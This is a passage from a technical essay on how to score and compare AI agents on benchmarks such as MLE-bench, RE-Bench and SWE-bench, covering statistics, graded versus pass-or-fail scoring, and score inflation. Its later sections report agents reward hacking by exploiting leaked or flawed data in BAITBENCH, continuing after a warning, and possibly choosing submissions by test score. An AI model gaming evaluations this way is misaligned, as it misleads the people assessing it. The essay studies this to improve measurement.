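$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}, \qquad \rho_s(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of problems with } r_{p,s} \le \tau}{n}$$

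This curve is a *performance profile*. At $\tau = 1$ it gives the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and for very large $\tau$ it gives the share that it solved at all. Of four optimisation programs in one of their tests, LOQO was the fastest on about 61% of the problems. SNOPT was fastest far less often, but it solved over 90% of the problems within about 40 times the best program's time on each. Which program is better depends on how much slowness the user can accept, and a single average would have hidden that. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes that the main advantage of these profiles is that they show both speed and success rate.

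One of $n$ problems can move a profile by at most $1/n$, which is negligible with hundreds of problems but 14 percentage points with RE-Bench's seven. The curves also depend on the best solver in the pool. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by plotting the share of runs above each normalised score. On their version, X is ahead of Y for every threshold from 0.3 up to 0.9, and Y is ahead from there to 2.5, so there is no overall winner. Qiang and colleagues, who wanted a single number for MLE-Dojo, use the area under the profile, which again requires choosing how to weight its parts.

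### Scoring the runs that fail

Each of these methods requires a score for runs that crashed or broke the rules, and the choice of that score can matter more than the choice of mean. One example is the comparison between an agent that scores 0.9 on 70% of its tasks and fails the other 30%, and a dependable agent that scores 0.7 on every task.

| Treatment of failed runs | Agent that often fails | Dependable agent |
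|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Scored 0.2 (program unchanged, expert at 5×), arithmetic mean | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Scored 0, arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Scored 0.2, harmonic mean | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Scored −1, arithmetic mean | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Scored 0.001, harmonic mean | 0.003 | 0.70 |

Leaving failures out is the hardest choice to defend. Dolan and Moré warn that discarding every problem on which any solver failed biases the results against the most robust solvers, because their successes on hard problems are discarded too. Assigning a penalty to failures avoids this, but they call the size of the penalty a subjective choice. Their profiles need no penalty, because a problem that a solver fails never counts as a success for that solver, however large $\tau$ gets.

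Computing the area under a performance profile requires a ratio for each failed model. Qiang and colleagues derive this ratio from the lowest valid score that any model achieved on the task. The penalty for a crash then depends on how badly some other model did, which seems odd.

Scoring a failure as 0 is reasonable when 0 means no improvement, since a user can discard broken code and keep the original. But it gives an agent that crashes the same score as one that runs but achieves no improvement. Reporting failures separately distinguishes the two. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks taken from papers, reports a completion rate (the share of sub-tasks with valid results) alongside its performance score. Dong and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the share of valid runs first, then the mean score.

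### How much do repeated runs vary?

The same agent can win a medal on one run and crash on the next, so evaluators repeat their runs. Chan and colleagues ran most agents three times on each MLE-bench competition, but ran o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o 36 times (they call the repeats seeds). They reported the mean medal rate with its *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of repeats.

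| Agent (all with AIDE) | Repeats | Medal rate and standard error |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16 | 16.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 7.6 ± 1.8 |

Claude's standard error is larger only because it had fewer repeats. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number of repeats gives a standard deviation of about 3 points per pass for both Claude and GPT-4o. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which would be 3.6 points for Claude's ± 1.8. But an estimate of spread from three numbers is itself very uncertain, and the usual statistical correction for this replaces the 2 with 4.3. Claude's interval then runs from about 0% to 15%, so the results cannot show whether Claude or GPT-4o is better, though they do show that o1-preview is better than GPT-4o.

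Three repeats are a reasonable compromise for such an expensive benchmark, but they can distinguish only between agents whose scores are far apart. If all three runs happened to win the same number of medals, the standard error would be zero, which would understate the uncertainty.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often results from only a few runs are misleading. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs at random, treating each set as a separate study. With three or five runs, as in most published comparisons, the median score varied so much that the published order of two algorithms was probably wrong. A researcher using the median would need about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean required considerably fewer runs. Agarwal and colleagues also tested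 the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, and found its intervals too narrow with three runs but good with ten.

Timing the same code repeatedly shows whether the timing is reliable, but not whether a model would write equally fast code on a second attempt. Ma and colleagues argue that differences between systems on SWE-fficiency are real because the scores vary by less than 0.5% between measurements. But they let each model attempt each task only once, and the 0.5% comes from timing the results again. Dong and colleagues' single tier suggests that the remaining uncertainty is large.

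### What can seven tasks establish?

More repeats reduce the uncertainty about an agent's performance on the benchmark's own tasks, but not about its performance on similar ones. Even with unlimited repeats, a medal rate of 16.9% over 75 competitions could have a standard error of up to 4.3 points as an estimate for Kaggle competitions in general. That is about four times the published standard error, which covers only the variation between repeats. The 4.3-point calculation assumes that the 75 competitions are a random sample, which they are not.

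With seven tasks the problem is much worse. Suppose an agent's true scores on RE-Bench were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4. The mean is 0.70, slightly above the human experts' 0.64. If we treat the seven tasks as a sample from a larger family of research tasks, the 95% interval for the agent's mean score on that family is about 0.3 to 1.1. The agent could be much worse than the average expert, or better than the reference solutions.

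Comparing two agents on the same tasks is easier, because a hard task is hard for both. If two agents were equally good, one of them would win all seven tasks by luck once in 64 comparisons, and at least six of the seven once in eight. Winning all seven is therefore fairly strong evidence from the wins alone that one agent is better, while winning six is weak evidence. Some published RE-Bench averages cover only five tasks, and one of two equally good agents would win all five by luck once in 16 comparisons.

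Given enough runs, seven tasks can establish that one agent writes faster kernels than another or repairs a damaged model better. Large gaps on these tasks are informative, and with so few tasks there is no reason to hide them in an average. Dolan and Moré call it "a gross omission" to leave out the individual results for a small test set.

The closest evidence comes from robot-control research, where papers commonly compare algorithms on six simulated tasks. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed nine of these algorithms with confidence intervals and found that most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were said to improve on.

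Even a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can be too small to distinguish closely ranked entries. For the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues estimate that their test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 percentage points, but the largest gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.4 points. A similar benchmark would need about four times as many tasks to halve the detectable gap, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

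### Best-of-k estimates a different quantity

The average over runs estimates an agent's typical score. The best of k runs estimates the expected maximum of k attempts, which rises with k even if the agent stays the same. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its expected best-of-16 score is about 0.85 and its expected best-of-128 score is about 1.02. *ResearchGym* rightly reports both the mean and the best of k, but it treats the best of k as the upper limit of what the agent can do, when it is a limit only for that k.

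Someone who makes k runs and reports the best has a single observation of this maximum and no way to put an error bar on it. A better method is to make more than k runs and average the maximum over every possible choice of k from among them. With the scores sorted from lowest, $x_{(1)}$, to highest, $x_{(n)}$, that average is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the chance that the $i$-th lowest score is the best of a random $k$, which happens when the other $k-1$ all come from the $i-1$ scores below it. The best-of-$k$ estimate is the counterpart of pass@k for graded scores. For runs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the best-of-2 estimate is (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9)/6, or about 0.68, compared with a mean of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.90. The maximum depends on a single run, and without that run it would be 0.50.

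Comparing one algorithm's maximum score with another's final score has produced wrong rankings. Agarwal and colleagues describe how CURL, an Atari algorithm, appeared to beat an older one, DER, when CURL's reported maximum scores were compared with DER's final scores. When they scored DER by CURL's method, it came out far above CURL's published result, and their own runs strongly favoured DER.

Several short attempts can also solve more tasks than one long attempt with the same total step limit. On GSO, which has 102 tasks, Shetty and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini either one run of up to 400 steps or eight runs of up to 50. The long run solved two tasks (1.96%), while the short runs together solved nine (8.82%), counting a task as solved if any of the eight runs succeeded. With so few successes, the size of the advantage is uncertain, though a second model showed a similar pattern.

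As with pass@k, the eight short runs are worth that much only to a user who can tell which one succeeded. Ma and colleagues report single attempts because a software project's maintainers cannot review several versions of every proposed change.

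## What does pass-or-fail grading lose, and when is it the better choice?

Reducing a score to pass or fail at a threshold makes it harder to tell two agents apart, so a benchmark needs more tasks or more runs to show the same difference. Medical statisticians have worked out the size of this increase, because drug trials often reduce a measurement to whether the patient responded. In *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, Snapinn and Jiang (2007) calculated how many patients each of two groups needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference between them, when both groups' results follow bell curves of equal width. The figures below are for group averages 0.2 standard deviations apart.

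| Position of the threshold | Pass rates | Needed to compare averages | Needed to compare pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the averages | 54.0% and 46.0% | 526 | 827 |
| One standard deviation higher | 18.4% and 13.6% | 526 | 1,204 |
| Two standard deviations higher | 2.9% and 1.8% | 526 | 4,053 |

At best, the threshold raises the number of patients by almost 60%, and at worst nearly eightfold. For small differences, the ratio of the two sample sizes is approximately

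$$\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n_{\text{graded}}} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2 f(x_0)^2}$$

where $p$ is the share of results that pass, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $f(x_0)$ is the height of the curve at the threshold $x_0$. In the middle of a bell curve with $\sigma = 1$, this is 0.25/0.16, or about 1.6. The height matters because a slight improvement turns a fail into a pass only for results that were already close to the threshold. Two standard deviations out, there are few of those.

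By this estimate, 40 tasks graded pass or fail are as informative as about 25 tasks with quality scores when the threshold is in the middle of the agents' results, and about five when it is two standard deviations away. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores rarely follow a bell curve, but it suggests that a fixed threshold works best for the limited time that agents' results are near it.

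### Differences among passes and among failures

Pass-or-fail grading can hide large differences in program speed. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up, with eight hours for each. Every agent produced correct programs on at least 26 of the tasks, so grading correctness alone puts the agents close together. The main score is the average share of running time removed, so a correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50%. On this score, the agents range from 25.5% to 67.4%. The table shows five of them.

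| Agent's model | Tasks at least 1.25× faster | Tasks at least 2× faster | Running time removed | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 | 23 | 67.4% | 3.83× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 22 | 59.4% | 3.94× |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 13 | 42.5% | 2.47× |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 24 | 8 | 37.9% | 1.92× |
| GLM-5.2 | 15 | 12 | 34.0% | 1.98× |

When a pass requires a 1.25× speedup, GPT-6.1 Terra passes nine more tasks than GLM-5.2, but when it requires 2×, Terra passes four fewer. Terra produced a correct program on all 32 tasks and Kimi K3 on only 28, yet Kimi K3 removed more running time. The graded measures also rank Sonnet and Opus differently. Sonnet removed more running time, but Opus has a higher geometric mean, which gives more credit for very large speedups.

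A graded score also does not reliably rank every agent. Most agents ran each task once, and scores from repeat runs of two agents had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Below the two Claude agents, every gap between adjacent agents in the ranking could be due to chance.

Failed attempts also differ in how much they got right. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of research tasks, scores each task 1 or 0 and also records the share of its sub-criteria that the agent met. That share is 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points higher than the pass rate, depending on the agent. On tasks they failed, the stronger agents met about 65% of the sub-criteria and the weaker ones about 52%.

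The shortfall is largest for weak agents, so the strict grade widens the gap between weak and strong agents by up to 14 points. Thus a pass-or-fail grade can separate agents better than a quality score, even though it discards information.

### Re-scoring the same runs

Losing detail matters for a ranking only if the detail would have changed it. Dong and colleagues tested this by re-scoring previously released runs from eight benchmarks, so any change in the results must come from the scoring. MLE-bench, ALE-Bench, SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune (in which models speed up numerical programs) all measure results as a quantity. METR's tasks partly do, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were included for breadth.

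They compare three ways of scoring: pass or fail against the benchmark's existing reference, pass or fail against a stricter threshold, and a graded score. The graded score is their clipped log-ratio or, for Kaggle metrics, its linear counterpart.

Dong and colleagues then sort the agents into tiers for each way of scoring. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good and each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about two pairs would look different by luck. They cite standard resampling tests that correct for this by estimating how large the biggest gap between equally good agents would be by chance, and accepting only gaps larger than that.

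They also use a *saturation index*, which measures how crowded the top of a ranking is. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, introduced it and found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. Their formula compares the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

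$SE$ is the standard error of the gap and $n$ is the number of test items. $S$ is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.01 to 0.3 low and those from 0.7 to 0.9 high. Because the formula has no term for the highest attainable score, it can't distinguish a benchmark that agents have nearly solved from one on which they are all stuck at the same low level, a situation Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

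The usual standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ so that very large test sets don't dominate. Scores of 0.90 and 0.85 on 400 items give an index of 0.79 with the square root and 0.01 without it. When they made the same switch on their 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed, but fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index is therefore more useful for comparing two ways of scoring than for declaring a benchmark finished. Dong and colleagues make such comparisons with a version adapted to agents that attempt the same tasks.

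### Ties that come from the grade

On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the error in the benchmark's tests. Dong and colleagues measured that error with SWE-ABS, a stronger set of tests designed to catch faulty patches that the original tests accept. Correcting the grades changed the order of neighbouring agents no more than randomly deleting a sixth of each agent's passes did, so better tests alone would probably not produce a reliable ranking of the top agents. This result assumes that the stronger tests are right, and Dong and colleagues could estimate the effect of wrongly failed patches only by simulation.

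In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu and colleagues found that the leading agents on this benchmark all solve the same 285 of its 500 problems and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 can distinguish them. They sort the agents into three tiers, or two with a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, but warn that sharing a tier doesn't prove that agents are equally good.

ALE-Bench gives the clearest evidence for graded scores. When Dong and colleagues graded its runs pass or fail against the median human contestant, the top ten models fell into a single tier. When the same runs are scored by contest result, the models fall into three tiers. Nearly half of the runs beat the median human, and a pass-or-fail grade doesn't record by how much.

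*ALE-Bench* (2025) reports results on the scale of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site that gives each range of scores a colour. Cyan covers 1,200 to 1,599, and red starts at 2,800. If passing meant beating a median contestant who scored 1,000, a run at the bottom of the cyan range and one well into the red range would receive the same grade.

Dong and colleagues found that raising the pass threshold helped separate the newest models but gave 89% of the earlier ones a score of zero, which hid the differences among them. The graded score can compare models in both groups on one scale.

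A shared scale also makes it easier to replace old tasks with harder ones. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, and linked the two by re-running only three reference agents. Their accuracy was within 1 to 3 points of that from re-running every old model.

ALE-Bench is also the main evidence for the claim that pass-or-fail grades stop separating models as newer ones arrive. Some of the models' dates are reconstructed. AlgoTune shows the same pattern only weakly, and MLE-bench doesn't show it at all.

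### Three models with the same number of passes

Terminal-Bench's released results contained only passes and fails, so Dong and colleagues re-ran some of the tasks whose tests measure a quantity. Recording that quantity took one or two extra lines of code per task.

Three models tied on passes, but on one task the median speedup was 10.9× for one model and 1.3× for the other two. The official grade doesn't show this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing a model for that job.

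The result for a single task is striking, but the overall result is weaker. When Dong and colleagues combined all the re-run tasks, the graded score from three trials barely separated the tied models. They also regard the references for four tasks as too weak, because scores on those tasks were clipped so often. The re-run shows that useful measurements can be recovered with little extra effort, but it doesn't establish a reliable new ranking of the three models.

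### Where the threshold did as well or better

On MLE-bench, however, medals separate the leading agents better than the graded score does. The saturation index for those agents is 0.10 with medals and 0.73 with the graded score, and the graded score also sorts the top ten into one fewer tier.

If the adapted index keeps the same exponential form, 0.10 means that the leading agents are about 1.5 standard errors apart, and 0.73 means about 0.6. Medals therefore separate the leading agents better, but 1.5 is still short of the 2 or so standard errors usually required for a reliable difference, so medals don't show which agent is best.

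The graded scores have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. A few extreme scores can make the average too uncertain to reveal a steady lead. Suppose agent A scores 0.2 higher than agent B in 74 of 75 competitions and 10 lower in the last. A's average lead is 0.064 with a standard error of 0.136, so the average can't show that A is better, even though A won 74 times. A medal count would limit the effect of the bad competition to one medal.

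Clipping scores to between 0 and 3 helps a great deal in this example. A then loses the last competition by at most 3, and its average lead is at least 0.157, with a standard error of 0.043. But differences of up to 3 can still be large compared with the usual gap between two good agents, and they arise easily on MLE-bench because its leaderboards are crowded. In the tabular competition where the median accuracy is 0.953 and every medal starts at 0.956, a linear score that is 0 at the median and 1 at the medal threshold would reach 3 at an accuracy of only 0.962.

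The formula for sample sizes leads to the same conclusion. For the double exponential, a curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, the height at the centre is 0.71 when $\sigma = 1$. The ratio is then 0.25/0.5, so a threshold in the middle would need half as much data as the average to detect the same difference. Taking a plain average of graded scores can therefore lose information, even though a graded score in principle contains more than a pass-or-fail result.

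Ko and colleagues took a less favourable view of medals after testing six agents on 17 MLE-bench competitions. In nine of the 17, no agent won a medal. The unmodified AIDE scaffold won gold in 11.8% of attempts, twice the rate of a version called Fusion, which combines several candidate programs into one. Yet Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its mean percentile was 10.4 points higher. AIDE won only six golds and Fusion three, and one more gold would raise either rate by about two percentage points.

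These findings can be reconciled with those of Dong and colleagues. Only 67 of the 306 submissions that Ko and colleagues examined won a medal, and a threshold loses the most information when agents usually fail to reach it. Dong and colleagues compared the leading agents, which win medals often enough for the medal rate to be informative. A percentile also can't be as extreme as an unclipped linear score, because it always lies between 0 and 100.

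Dong and colleagues found that only 3.7% of the runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, so measuring how far a run exceeds it would add little. A graded score could still give partial credit to runs that fall short, but Kwa and colleagues tried this and thought that it overstated what recent models could do.

On SWE-fficiency and AlgoTune, the graded score separates models into at least as many tiers as the pass-or-fail grade does. But SWE-fficiency's official score put all seven models in one tier, which suggests that the choice of average can weaken a benchmark's ability to separate models more than the choice between graded and pass-or-fail scoring.

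### The case for thresholds

Pass-or-fail results have the advantage of being easier to understand, especially for readers outside the field. Most people can understand "The agent matched the expert on 5% of tasks" with little explanation, but to interpret an average log-ratio of 0.43 they need to know the baseline, the reference and what the logarithm does.

But a pass-or-fail grade is only as reliable as the tests that produce it. In 18.8% of the problems OpenAI audited in SWE-bench Verified, the tests checked for features that the description doesn't mention. For example, one description covers a single fault in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, while the tests cover three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

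Benchmarks can also estimate a pass rate from the underlying scores instead of only counting passes. Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, describe a method for clinical trials that keeps the definition of a response but estimates the response rate from the underlying measurements. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to increasing the sample size by more than 30%. Suppose an agent's ten runs average 0.90 of the expert's speed, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and none reaches the pass threshold of 0.95. The observed pass rate is zero, but a normal distribution fitted to the results gives an estimate of about 5%. This estimate keeps the same definition of a pass, but it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, so it would be less reliable with heavy tails.

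Extreme results can distort an average. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test run 1,000 times as fast and another run at a tenth of its original speed. The geometric mean speedup is 10×, even though the patch seriously slows down part of the program. They saw agents make changes of this kind. A pass-or-fail threshold limits the effect of outliers because no task can count for more than one success.

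A threshold doesn't fully remove the problem, because each GSO task has several speed tests and the grader has to combine their results before applying the threshold. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2 in their example, so the patch fails. Clipping also limits the influence of any one task, without reducing every result to 0 or 1, but the MLE-bench result shows that clipping doesn't always limit that influence enough.

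Shetty and colleagues also found that speedups over the original program differed considerably between three machines, while the pass rate stayed the same. The pass rate was probably stable mainly because it relied on a comparison with the expert's program on the same machine, and a graded score can be based on that comparison too.

**Tasks with one correct answer.** The case for pass-or-fail grading is very strong for bug fixes, because most have no quality to measure beyond whether they work. The usual alternative, counting the tests that a patch passes, can be worse. If a SWE-bench problem has one test that checks the repair and 51 that the program already passed, an empty patch would score 98%.

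Partial credit makes more sense when the parts of a task are useful by themselves, as some parts of a research task may be. The score then depends on how the designers divide and weight the task, which is another judgement that readers have to trust.

Pass-or-fail grading suits decisions that depend on a threshold. A software team either merges a patch or doesn't, and a program that must respond within a second is useless if it takes two. Snapinn and Jiang accept thresholds in cases like these. They give the example of a test result that determines whether a patient goes to hospital. The share of patients past that threshold is relevant, even though measuring it takes more data. They object to thresholds that nobody would act on, such as a weight loss of 5%, which separates a loss of 4.9% from one of 5.1% but groups 5.1% with 20%.

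Users also need different passing thresholds. They can set their own if a benchmark publishes the measurement from each run, but not if it records only whether each run passed. An average score isn't enough, because users can't calculate a pass rate from it. SWE-bench already publishes the result for each problem for every entry, a practice that Liu and colleagues praise and that not all leaderboards follow.

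Using a threshold doesn't ensure that a difference between agents is important, either. With enough runs, even the difference between pass rates of 40% and 41% can be statistically reliable. Snapinn and Jiang therefore advise asking first whether a difference is real, usually with the full measurements, and only then whether it is large enough to matter. For the second question, they suggest looking at the average difference and at pass rates for several thresholds. *Accelerate Bench* comes close to this by reporting an average and the share of tasks that exceed each of several speedups.

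### Reporting validity, quality and cost separately

Dong and colleagues propose keeping pass-or-fail grading for validity and measuring quality on a graded scale. A fixed program, called the gate, first checks that the result works and that the agent hasn't tampered with the test. The quality score is then either the clipped log-ratio or its linear counterpart. For example, a machine bracket must carry its load to be valid, and among valid brackets, a lighter one scores higher. The dollars (at dated prices), tokens, steps and time used by the run are measured separately and never enter the quality score.

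Language models may help write the check and the quality measure, and people audit the code, but no model judges the runs. Dong and colleagues describe this rule as a design position rather than a finding.

They would compare agents first on the share of valid runs and then on average quality, with invalid runs scoring 0. Followed strictly, this order could place a dependable agent that improves nothing above one that fails slightly more often but does excellent work. Grouping similar validity rates into tiers makes that less likely. On Accelerate Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 had 28 valid results and GPT-6.1 Terra had 32. If the two were equally dependable, the four tasks where only one of them had a valid result would all favour the same agent one time in eight, so the gap in validity is too weak to rank them. Opus is clearly ahead on quality, removing 59.4% of the running time against Terra's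 37.9%.

Reporting validity separately also prompts readers to ask why runs failed. In three of Opus's four failures, its provider's safety system stopped the run because of cybersecurity or biology content. On the other 29 tasks, Opus removed an average of 65.6% of the running time, close to Sonnet's 67.4% over all 32.

A score that combines quality and cost depends heavily on the exchange rate between them. Dong and colleagues tried such a score on ALE-Bench, varying how large an improvement in quality should offset a given increase in cost. When they moved the rate from 0.5 to 2, 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs in the rankings changed places. For the later group of models, the combined score mostly ranked them by price. Its rank correlation with the human contest rating was −0.35, so models with better ratings tended to rank lower.

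*ALE-Bench* describes the contest rating as less suitable for AI agents than a simple average, because the rating includes adjustments for people who skip some contests. But those adjustments could hardly explain a negative correlation.

When a benchmark reports cost separately from quality, there is often no single winner. Dong and colleagues propose showing which agents no rival beats on both quality and cost, and requiring anyone who claims an overall lead to give the range of exchange rates between quality and cost for which the claim holds. A buyer can then choose according to budget.

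Dong and colleagues' method requires a quantity that a program can compute, and much professional work has none. They give the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which trained reviewers grade work on tasks written by professionals. GDPval has neither a fixed validity check nor a single number to improve, so the method can't score it.

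## How can a quality score be inflated?

A score is inflated when the same solution would do worse on new cases, or when the agent earned it without doing the intended work. Test answers can leak into the data, the agent can use test scores to choose its submission, the model may have seen solutions in training, or the agent can exploit the scoring code. Exploiting the code is always cheating, but the other three can inflate the score of an agent that follows every rule.

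### Answers left in the data

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test answers reaches the agent. On its page for MLE-bench, OpenAI lists four of the benchmark's 75 competitions as having files that give away answers. In one, on recognising gestures, the test files contain the labels. In two others, on locating smartphones and outlining structures in kidney images, stray files make it trivial to get a perfect or nearly perfect score. In the fourth, the task is to predict which online requests for free pizza succeeded, and one field gives the username of the person who sent the pizza, if known. An ordinary model trained on all the fields would learn to use this field, so an agent could win a medal without noticing the leak.

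Medals in four competitions add 5.3 percentage points to an entry's medal rate, more than the gap between most neighbouring entries on the leaderboard. The pizza competition is also one of the 22 in MLE-bench Lite, where a medal in it adds 4.5 points. OpenAI thinks the benchmark should drop this competition, but has postponed all fixes to a second version so that existing results stay comparable. Until then, new entrants must include the flawed competitions in their scores.

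OpenAI marks entries submitted after 24 April 2025 if their authors report that the agent uses leaked test labels. In a copy of the page from April 2026, the two highest entries, Disarray (with a medal rate of 77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), have this mark. The page doesn't show how much the leaks added to either score. Unmarked entries may also have benefited, since the mark depends on authors noticing and reporting the leak.

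A test set can also leak through the way it was split from the training data. In a speech-recognition competition on MLE-bench, some of the same speakers may appear in both sets, so a model could score well partly by having learned their voices. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial tasks to measure how often agents exploit flaws in the data. In the first, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

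$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The agent can learn the first term from the features $x$, but the offset $b_e$ is unrelated to them. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can recover an entity's offset by averaging that entity's training results. This doesn't work on a hidden test set, which contains only new entities. In the second task, the public test set contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method can reliably beat 50%.

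Seven agents made 180 runs each. Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The rate was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. In the hacked runs on the first two tasks, the typical error was about 1.0 higher on the hidden test set than on the public one, compared with 0.01 higher in the other runs.

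It is debatable whether some of this should be called "hacking". In half of the runs, the agents were told only to optimise the public score, and using an entity's past results is sensible if the same entities will reappear. But when Prasad and colleagues added a rule warning against such shortcuts, the hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

### Choosing by the test score

Suppose that an agent writes 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 0.80. On a test set of 400 examples, the standard error of a measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/400}$, or 0.02, so some versions will score above 0.80 by luck. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of $k$ measured accuracies averages

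$$0.80 + 0.02\,c_k$$

where $c_k$ is the expected largest of $k$ draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 20 versions, $c_k$ is 1.87, and the best score averages 0.837 even though no version is better than 0.80.

| Versions tried | Best score, 400 test examples | Best score, 40,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.802 |
| 20 | 0.837 | 0.804 |
| 100 | 0.850 | 0.805 |

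The inflation is small when the test set is large, though on a crowded leaderboard a gain of 0.004 can be enough to win a medal. The inflation is also smaller when the versions make mistakes on the same examples, as versions of one program usually do.

In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain is real. If the true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 20 scores on the small test set averages 0.853, while the true accuracy of the chosen version averages 0.826. About half of the improvement over 0.80 would disappear on new data.

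In the coin-flip task, the best score can rise without any real improvement. The task's smallest version has 20 test rows, so an agent that submitted 20 random sets of guesses would get a best accuracy of about 0.71 on average.

MLE-bench's checking tool gives agents no scores, which should prevent them from choosing a submission by its test score. But the teams that run the benchmark have the test labels on their own machines, along with a command that grades any submission, so this protection depends on how each team sets up its agent. OpenAI lists grading reports for every entry, but public source code for only three of the top ten. A grading report gives the score of the final submission and can't show whether the agent chose it by test score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that choosing this way can add 9 to 13 points to the medal rate.

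NatureBench, the set of tasks from Nature-family papers, lets an agent submit repeatedly during its four hours and each time shows it its exact score on every test set and its best score so far. *NatureBench* reports that on the tasks most open to abuse, frequent submission was overwhelmingly legitimate iteration. That rules out most deliberate gaming, but even honest iteration can raise the best score by luck. An agent that only just matches a published result after many submissions may well fall short of it on new data.

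### Solutions the model has already seen

Kaggle's winners often explain their methods in public posts, which may be in language models' training data. Chan and colleagues tested whether this raised GPT-4o's scores on MLE-bench. They measured the model's familiarity with a text as the average probability it gave to each successive word or word fragment, since models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. They applied this measure to each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better in competitions whose pages and posts were more familiar by this measure.

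A lack of correlation between an agent's familiarity with competitions and its scores doesn't rule out that familiarity inflates those scores, because competitions differ in difficulty. If the most discussed competitions were also the hardest, familiarity could raise the agent's score in each of them, and their difficulty could hide the effect.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing each competition with a disguised version of itself. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't need. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the test could have missed a real difference of about two points, or about a quarter of the agent's medal rate. An agent might also recognise a competition from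 its data, even with a rewritten description.

Both tests used GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues "make no guarantees about future models". Later models may have trained on more of Kaggle's material, and on MLE-bench's own code and discussions of it, which did not exist when GPT-4o was trained. A stronger model can also make better use of a winning strategy it remembers. OpenAI has since found that models had seen some SWE-bench Verified problems and solutions in training. We therefore can't tell from the 2024 results whether prior exposure contributes to the much higher medal rates of 2026. Competitions that are still running are a better test, because nobody has published the winning solution yet.

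MLE-bench checks for plagiarism with a program called Dolos, which compares an agent's code with the 50 top public notebooks from the same competition. Dolos ignores the names of variables and functions and looks for shared sequences of 23 code elements. Submissions that are more than 60% similar to any notebook are disqualified and sent for review. Chan and colleagues found no such submissions among the medal winners, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to detect an agent that reuses a winner's general strategy but writes its own code.

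A second tool uses a language model to check the agent's logs for rule violations, such as writing predictions by hand. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions for that reason, or about 29 of some 200, and human reviewers cleared them all. Running the check takes little effort, but this many false alarms create a lot of work for reviewers.

### Tricking the scoring code

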